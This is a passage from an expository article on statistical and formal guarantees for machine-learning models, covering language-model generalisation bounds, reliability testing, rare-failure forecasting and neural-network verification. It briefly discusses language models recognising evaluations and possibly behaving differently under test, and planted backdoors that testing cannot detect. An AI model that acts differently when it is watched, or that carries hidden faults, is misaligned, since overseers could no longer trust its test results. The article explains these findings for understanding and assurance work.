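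Compression bounds are tighter for rules with short descriptions. The developers choose a code in advance, and a rule that takes k bits to write in that code gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. A network that compresses to 100 bits therefore has about the same six-point gap as before, even if it has millions of parameters. The bound is valid even if the code suits the problem badly, but it will be loose because the trained network will have a long description.

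PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to predictors that draw a network at random from a probability distribution. The developers fix one distribution over networks before training, called the prior, and training produces another, called the posterior. The penalty depends on how far the posterior is from the prior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the training procedure can be anything, because the bound depends only on the posterior it produces and how well that posterior fits the data.

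In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the posterior that made the bound smallest. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that by 2022, researchers using compression had bounded the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, at 40.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also notes that many such bounds hold only for randomised networks, and that good ones have usually required compressing the network first.

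### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers score the model in bits by averaging −log₂ of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens scores 15.62 bits.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, so that all its weights could be computed from a random starting point and a much shorter list of numbers, which they then rounded and compressed. The formula needs errors of limited size, but a single very surprising token could make the score arbitrarily bad, so they mixed some uniform guessing into the model's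 predictions.

The resulting bound was 12.12 bits, which means that on average the model does better than guessing on new documents from the same source. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. A GPT-2 that the researchers trained in the ordinary way did far better on held-out text, scoring 4.35 bits to the compressed model's 10.53. Its bound, however, was 70.76 bits, which is too high to guarantee that it does better than guessing.

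Those bounds treated each document as one data point, because tokens within a document depend on one another. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as a data point by using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. This let them work with public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that others had compressed to about two bits per weight after ordinary training. They measured the models' fit on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

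| Source | Model | Bits per token, at most | Wrong top guess for the next token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 96.41% |
| Same | GPT-2, same size, trained normally | 70.76 | 100% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| Same | LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.26% |
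| Both | Uniform guessing | 15.62 (GPT-2), 14.97 (LLaMA2) | 99.99% |

The formula explains most of the difference between the two LLaMA2 models. At two bits per weight, the smaller model takes roughly 14 billion bits to describe. The ratio of those bits to the 1.2 trillion tokens is close to that of 100 bits to 10,000 patients, so the penalty on the error rate is again about six points. The larger model takes ten times as many bits, which raises the penalty to about 20 points. Its better fit to the text doesn't make up for the larger penalty.

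The 2024 bounds also don't cover new contexts, which are what a user normally supplies. The theorem bounds the average error a model would make if the next token were drawn again after each context in the sampled text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model can't do well on the new draws by memorising the old ones. They also estimated this average error for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it is an observation about a few models, not part of the proof. Neither set of bounds covers whether what a model writes is true. The bounds were worse for the versions of LLaMA2 that Meta had adapted for conversation.

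More recent work has mostly looked for shorter descriptions. *Requential Coding* (2026) presents a code whose bounds improve as models grow with the amount of data fixed at 2 billion tokens, as does the models' performance on test text. Bounds based on rounding the weights were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. According to the paper, the certified gap would shrink to zero with scale if the observed trend persists, though expecting it to persist is itself an inductive assumption.

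Researchers can also start from an existing model, so that the bound's complexity penalty covers only what they change. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* takes the pre-trained model as given and compresses only the update from further training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and bounds the error of a chosen prompt, the text that instructs the model. It uses a prior that favours some prompts, because there are so many possible prompts that treating them all alike gives vacuous bounds when data is scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes inequality to language models that act as judges, and needs no held-out data to evaluate the bound. It still assumes independent examples from a single distribution.

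### Guarantees relative to a choice of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bounds of this kind to answer the no-free-lunch theorems. Those theorems concern methods that turn data alone into predictions, whereas choosing the rule with the fewest training errors also requires someone to supply the set H. For any finite H and any distribution, the chosen rule's expected true error is within √(ln|H| / 2n) of the best rule's in H. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules and 10,000 patients, that is 5.9 percentage points. By the same bound, choosing the rule with the most training errors gives an expected true error within 5.9 points of the worst rule's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore call choosing the rule with the fewest errors more sensible, and the proof does not assume that the world is easy to learn from.

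They call this a model-relative justification, where "model" means the set H and not a trained network. It is relative because even the best rule in H may be poor. If the developers at hospital A consider only rules about the average brightness of an image, the theorem guarantees a rule nearly as good as the best brightness rule, but even that best rule might miss most pneumonias. A larger H is more likely to contain a good rule but weakens the guarantee. Although the theorem is a priori, the judgement that a particular H suits chest X-rays depends on experience.

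Simplicity doesn't settle the choice either. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the guarantee for a set of simple rules comes from the set's small size, and that an arbitrary set of the same size would have the same guarantee. Any individual rule can also be made short by choosing a code that gives it a short description. A compression bound therefore doesn't show that simple rules are more likely to be true.

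The data give the developers some evidence about their choice. If H is badly chosen, its rules will usually have high training errors. If one of them is wrong on only 4% of the training patients, the earlier bound limits its true error to about 10%, whether or not H was a good choice. The bound requires only that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution and that H is fixed in advance. But as with the earlier test claim, the 95% describes the procedure, not the particular rule that training selects. Someone convinced that we live in a coin-toss world could accept the theorem and still attribute the 4% to chance.

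Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning complicates model-relative justification. A typical network can represent almost any continuous function, depending on its weights, so the full set of possible weights expresses hardly any bias. Much of the bias seems to come from the optimisation procedure, which tends to find compressible solutions among the billions that fit the training data perfectly. Developers also choose network designs largely by trial and error. Hospital B therefore can't ask for a statement of the network's inductive bias and check it against what radiologists know. A compression bound measures how simple the solution is, but it doesn't explain why training found a simple one.

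### Whether this answers Hume

Learning theory assumes that observed and unobserved cases are sampled independently from one distribution, which builds in the resemblance between them that Hume asked about. Given this assumption, trusting the rules that have done well so far is provably better than betting against them. But the theorems don't support the assumption itself, and defending it from past experience is circular, as Hume argued, because that defense already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

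So learning theory moves Hume's problem without solving it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, saying that the regress of assumptions soon leads beyond machine learning to the original problem of induction. They also grant that their view doesn't fully explain why people's inferences succeed as often as they do. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has defended induction with theorems that drop the sampling assumption, but these compare a method's record with its rivals' as outcomes arrive and don't limit how often the method will be wrong.

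Sterkenburg argues that the regress needn't trouble us. He draws on a pragmatist tradition going back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that writing down a sceptical question isn't enough to create a real doubt. On this view, inquiry starts from beliefs that nobody actively doubts and tries to improve them. Model-relative guarantees help with this because they show which methods make good use of the assumptions people already accept.

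This is a reasonable reply to someone who doubts induction in general. It helps hospital B less, because hospital B has specific reasons to doubt that its patients and scanners resemble hospital A's. Suppose technicians at hospital A X-ray the sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves its own mark on the image. A rule that looks for the mark could have a low training error and a low true error there, and the bound would be correct for hospital A's next patient. If hospital B uses its portable machine for everyone, the rule will flag every patient there. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound applied only to patients at hospital A.

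## How much can testing before use establish?

Hospital B can run the finished pneumonia model on patients from its own archive and compare the model's flags with the patients' diagnoses. Because this tests one model that is already fixed, the calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or training history, unlike a bound computed on training data.

### What 1,000 fresh cases show

Suppose testers draw 1,000 patients independently from the population the model will serve, and the model is wrong about 50 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, with a factor of two to cover gaps in either direction, gives

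P(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043. With 95% confidence, the true error is therefore between 0.7% and 9.3%. The range is wide because the inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near one half. Using the exact probability of each possible number of errors narrows the range to roughly 3.7% to 6.5%.

The margin holds only if nobody used the 1,000 patients to choose the model. Developers might build 100 versions, each with a true error of 8% but with mistakes that fall on unrelated patients. If they test every version on the same 1,000 patients and keep the best, its measured error will typically be about 6%, and the two-point difference is due to luck. If they had fixed all 100 versions before testing, they could divide the 5% risk among the versions, as with the sets of rules in learning theory, and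 the margin would grow from 4.3 points to 6.4.

But developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again. Even if each test told them only whether the latest version had beaten the previous best, 100 tests could lead them to any of 2¹⁰⁰ final models, depending on the results. A margin of 19 points would cover all of them. Most developers don't exploit a test set so thoroughly, and their scores may be close to the truth, but the 4.3-point calculation no longer supports that claim. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires test data to be separate from the learning data. Repeated testing gradually undoes that separation, even if no test patient ever enters the training set.

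### The rule of three

Testers checking a safety claim often hope to see no failures at all. If they see none in n trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This assumes that the model fails on each case with the same probability p, independently of the other cases. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). That bound equals 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3, so a model with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing every case.

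A test of 1,000 cases without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 0.3%. But n includes only the cases in which the failure could have occurred, and a model can miss pneumonia only in patients who have it. A model that caught all 39 pneumonias in Zech and colleagues' Indiana data could still have a miss rate of about 7%. To support a miss rate below 1%, testers need 300 pneumonias without a miss. Where 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the NIH collection, testers would have to find and diagnose about 25,000 patients to get that many.

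### Why testing can't certify ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to fail far less often than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners, though the limit formally excluded software faults. They don't consider this too strict, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

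Under the rule of three, a system must run for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without failure to support a claimed rate of one failure per billion hours. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 340 years, assuming the copies meet independent conditions.

Also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. They noted that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

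Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that the trend would continue until each program reached the target. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Their argument has an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A computer can read stored X-rays far faster than patients arrive, but testing a learned model this way also requires knowing the right answer for each X-ray. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that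 cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation and the means of judging its answers were trustworthy.

Their 1993 paper also takes a Bayesian approach, starting with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updating it as evidence arrives. If an observer begins with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the system has, for that observer, a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system even odds of surviving the next billion.

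Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, often adds too little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing would still often fall short by several orders of magnitude. In 2011 they wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

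### How prior evidence lowers the burden

An assessor with good grounds for confidence needs less testing, but it is hard to express that confidence without adding assumptions that the evidence doesn't support. When a test has produced few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering target. Mathematicians then find which of the complete prior distributions that fit this belief is least favourable to the safety claim.

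*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles of driving without a fatality.

Now suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption puts the other 10% on a rate just above the human one, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is the human rate and ε the target, n fatality-free miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), so

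n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

The method reduces the testing needed only for people who already have other grounds for confidence, such as having verified a simple backup system that stops the car. This partial confidence can't support a claim stronger than the engineering target, however many miles the car then drives. Failures also increase the miles required. With 43 fatalities, the method would need 78.9 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 4.97 billion in the classical calculation.

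Assessors can also be less cautious than they intend. Salako and Muhammad studied a driving monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). If the log records a failure but not its type, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A hospital that logs the pneumonia model's errors without separating missed cases from false flags would have the same problem.

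### Statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose a way to turn sampling into a certificate that regulators could use. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require evidence of safety without specifying an acceptable failure rate or how to check it. In the first stage of their method, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand.

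In the second stage, testers draw images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those that the model classifies correctly. They make many randomly disturbed copies of each image and, for each copy, record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the testers use the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a misclassification. They average the estimates over the images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

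The method needs no access to the model's internals, and Levy and Perl report encouraging results. On small networks of 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact counts took hours. When testers introduced typing errors into a language model's input, the scores often failed the bell-curve test. The estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply when the scores don't follow a bell curve.

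These checks don't show that the method works for very rare failures. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one in a billion, but they report no measured failure rate for that system. At the 99% confidence level they mention, reducing Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion would take

ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

even if the estimated failure rate for every image were zero. Nor can a few thousand scores show that a bell curve still holds a billion to one out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate lapses if conditions in use move outside the tested range.

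The choice of images also limits the certificate. For the pneumonia model, this procedure would estimate how often small disturbances make the model miss pneumonia it had correctly flagged. It would leave out every patient whose pneumonia the model missed on the original image.

### When test cases differ from real ones

All these calculations assume that the test cases, however many there are, represent the cases in use. The York guidance therefore calls for evidence that covers all the defined operating scenarios.

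Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new setting requires, depending on how confident the testers are that it is like one already tested. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A, enough for the claim above, and its developers want to make the same claim in city B. If they are certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million miles in city B. At 80% confidence they need about 170 million, which is more than they needed in city A.

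The assessor began with 90% confidence that the car met its target in city A but has no such direct belief about city B, which explains the seemingly paradoxical last figure. Hospital B should likewise use any direct evidence it has of how the model performs on its own patients.

Testing a language model may change the behaviour that testers want to measure. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

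A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, passing every test bounds its failure rate only on inputs that look like tests. More tests of the same kind would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to real use.

### Forecasting rare failures

A small test can miss failures even when its queries come from the same distribution as real queries. If developers try 900 queries and see no failures, they can use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below one in 300. That is still compatible with 300 failures in the next 90,000 queries.

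In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each query by estimating its probability of producing a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

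To forecast the riskiest queries in a larger set, they converted each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assumed that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. A theorem about extreme values gives some support for this shape, but whether it holds for a particular model has to be tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their misuse experiments, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

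This forecast is useful for deciding what to fix before release, but it does not provide a guaranteed bound. A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that the queries in use would come from the same distribution as those in the test. People trying to misuse a model may instead change their queries as they learn what works.

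Two methods from 2026 make rare failures more common during testing, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from it, and reweight them to match the original model. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. This method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Under the rule of three, a bound that low would require 30,000 samples without a failure. Each estimate applies to a single query.

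*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages, without access to the model's internals. Suppose testers keep the worst tenth of a sample of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and keep the worst tenth of those. They then generate a third sample in the same way. If half the prompts in it cause the failure, the failure's estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The paper applies this method to excessively long answers from 12 models and repetitive answers from ten of them, using as few as 200 evaluations.

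But they generated their prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimates varied substantially with how they did the conversion. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment. Test prompts that resemble real conversations come closer to measuring that frequency. OpenAI uses such prompts to simulate deployment, but Eshra and colleagues note that these simulations lose precision when failures are rare enough.

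These methods also look for accidental failures. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no feasible amount of testing its outputs would reveal.

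## What can be proved about a trained network?

The planted faults that Goldwasser and colleagues described can survive any feasible amount of testing, partly because each test covers only one input. Formal verification covers every input in a set at once. It treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and tries to prove that its outputs have a stated property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem for a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ as deciding whether

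ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X

A program that attempts this is called a verifier. It may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lacks the property) or stop without an answer. Researchers most often study local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a chosen one. An example is the earlier claim that changing pixels by one grey level never removes an X-ray's flag.

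### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that f(x) is never above 1. Testing a million values of x without finding a failure would still leave infinitely many untested.

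Interval arithmetic replaces x with its whole range and works out the range of each later quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that f(x) ≤ 2, which is true but too weak, because the calculation includes the case where both units output 1, even though x and −x can't both be positive.

Splitting the range at zero fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, so f(x) ≤ 1.

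Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that the ranges it computes can be too wide but never too narrow. A claim it fails to prove may still be true. Such failures become more common in deeper networks, because each layer widens ranges that were already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with interval arithmetic in some layers of small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The output bounds of a two-layer network hardly changed, but those of a six-layer network moved by more than 700.

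### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input is positive for some members of X and negative for others. Splitting at zero settled both units in the example, but a network with more undecided units can need many more cases. If we average the outputs of k copies of f, each with its own input between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic again gives an upper bound of 2. Splitting the ranges of j inputs lowers the bound to 2 − j/k, so proving this way that the average never exceeds 1 requires splitting all k. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the proof needs 2ᵏ of them. Ten inputs need 1,024 cases, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

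A better method can prove this particular claim without splitting, but no known method avoids such growth for every network. The 2017 paper *Reluplex* showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe those problems have no fast solution.

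One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause looks like "a or b or not c". A network can encode such a list. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs in between, the network also computes

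t(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The sum of all these outputs can reach 0 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Proving that the sum is always above 0 therefore means proving that no such assignment exists.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers gave correct answers for every network in a set of 100 built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half of the problems had a solution. Planted faults can be much harder to find. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, finding an input that triggers the fault requires forging a digital signature, so a verifier that always found such inputs quickly would break the signature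 scheme.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford developed Reluplex and applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs were the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the option with the lowest score became the advice.

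Because the inputs were physical quantities, the researchers could write properties that pilots would understand. One of the ten they wrote was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. It first looks for a solution without deciding whether each unit is on or off, then repairs units whose outputs don't match their inputs, and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. The researchers proved several of the properties and found an input for which one network advised a turn that a property ruled out. Other checks timed out without an answer. Runs took from seconds to days.

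The same properties are now routine test cases. The 2026 competition used 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47.

### Linear bounds and branching

Most of the improvement comes from a better way to carry bounds through a network, called bound propagation. Interval arithmetic stores only a range for each unit, so it forgets how units depend on one another. The CROWN family of methods instead bounds each unit between two straight lines. If a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

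λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The method combines these lines layer by layer until it has linear bounds on the output in terms of the original input.

In the hand example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. The terms in x cancel, so the lines sum to 1. The method therefore proves f(x) ≤ 1 in one step, without splitting, and does the same for the average of 300 copies.

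The choice of λ can also matter. On inputs from 0 to 1, the function t(x) in the 3-SAT example has a maximum of ½. An upper bound on t needs a lower line for its ReLU unit, which gives

t(x) ≤ x − λ(2x − 1)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1 when λ is 0 or 1, but it equals ½ everywhere when λ is ½, which gives the best possible bound. A version called α-CROWN adjusts such slopes throughout the network using gradient methods, much as training adjusts weights.

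Better lines can't solve every problem. The upper line gives a lower bound of 0 on t(x) for every x, so the bound is the same at the forbidden input ½ as at the permitted inputs 0 and 1. To tell them apart, the verifier has to split into cases by the sign of 2x − 1. When 2x − 1 is negative, t(x) equals x, and when it is positive, t(x) equals 1 − x.

Branch and bound organises these splits. The verifier first tries to prove the claim with linear bounds. If they are too loose, it picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. It then calculates new bounds for each subproblem and splits again wherever they are still too loose. Proving every subproblem proves the original claim. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks,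 far below the worst case. They also found that bounds usually get tighter with each split, and they cut average running time by 17% to 30% by making several splits at once instead of checking after each one.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound. The β refers to extra variables that build each split into the bounds, so that a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems together. This uses a lot of memory. For one digit-reading network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 1.5 megabytes to store the weights and about 1.5 gigabytes for the slopes.

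### The 2026 results and the limits of scale

The verification competition has run every year since 2020, and α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers to compete on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

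The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Claims to settle | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 units | Turn advice meets stated properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Label stays the same under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
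| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The result for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, conflicts with Levy and Perl's statement that formal methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, since VGG-16 has millions. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. If only a few pixels can change, most units in a huge network may stay on or off throughout the input set, leaving few to split. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this set of problems, had also left out those that a simple method could easily solve.

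The traffic-sign networks show that good test scores don't imply stability. They classified between 82% and 96% of German test images correctly, but no verifier proved any of the 45 stability claims, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. One group of networks in the competition was trained this way. The network with the highest proved share classified 83.54% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of its answers were both correct and stable when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A wider network was correct more often, at 85.37%, but its proved share was only 60.28%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on a further 14.33% of images, so the wider network may be stable on more images than the narrower one.

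These methods are still far from being able to verify large language models. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, work around this by splitting a robot's controller in two. A large model interprets camera images and instructions, then passes a short list of bounded numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. The researchers verify only the small network and require its actions to be safe whatever numbers the large model sends. Even so, the verifier certifies only part of the range of possible inputs, up to a small statistical error. A separate program checks the robot's actions for the rest.

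### Checking the verifier

A proof from a verifier is only as trustworthy as the software that produced it. The verifier competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but its organizers can't always tell which answers are incorrect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organizers usually accept a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample.

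On the vision transformers, for instance, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT finished tenth overall and received ten penalties on other problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its 200 results may be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this set, left out most problems with known counterexamples and warns that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which finished second, received none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

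The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check. This would catch many errors, but computer arithmetic would remain a problem. Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each step, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Two machines may therefore place an output very close to a decision boundary on different sides of it. A hospital relying on a proof about its pneumonia model needs to know that the proof accounts for rounding on its own computers.

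### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an X-ray by making many copies, adding random noise to every pixel of each copy, and taking the network's most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The method doesn't require analysing the network's units. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

Suppose the network flags a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. The majority answer is then certain to stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

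R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies, and R measures the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, this allows either any single pixel to change completely or, on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, every pixel to change by about 1.3 of 255 grey levels.

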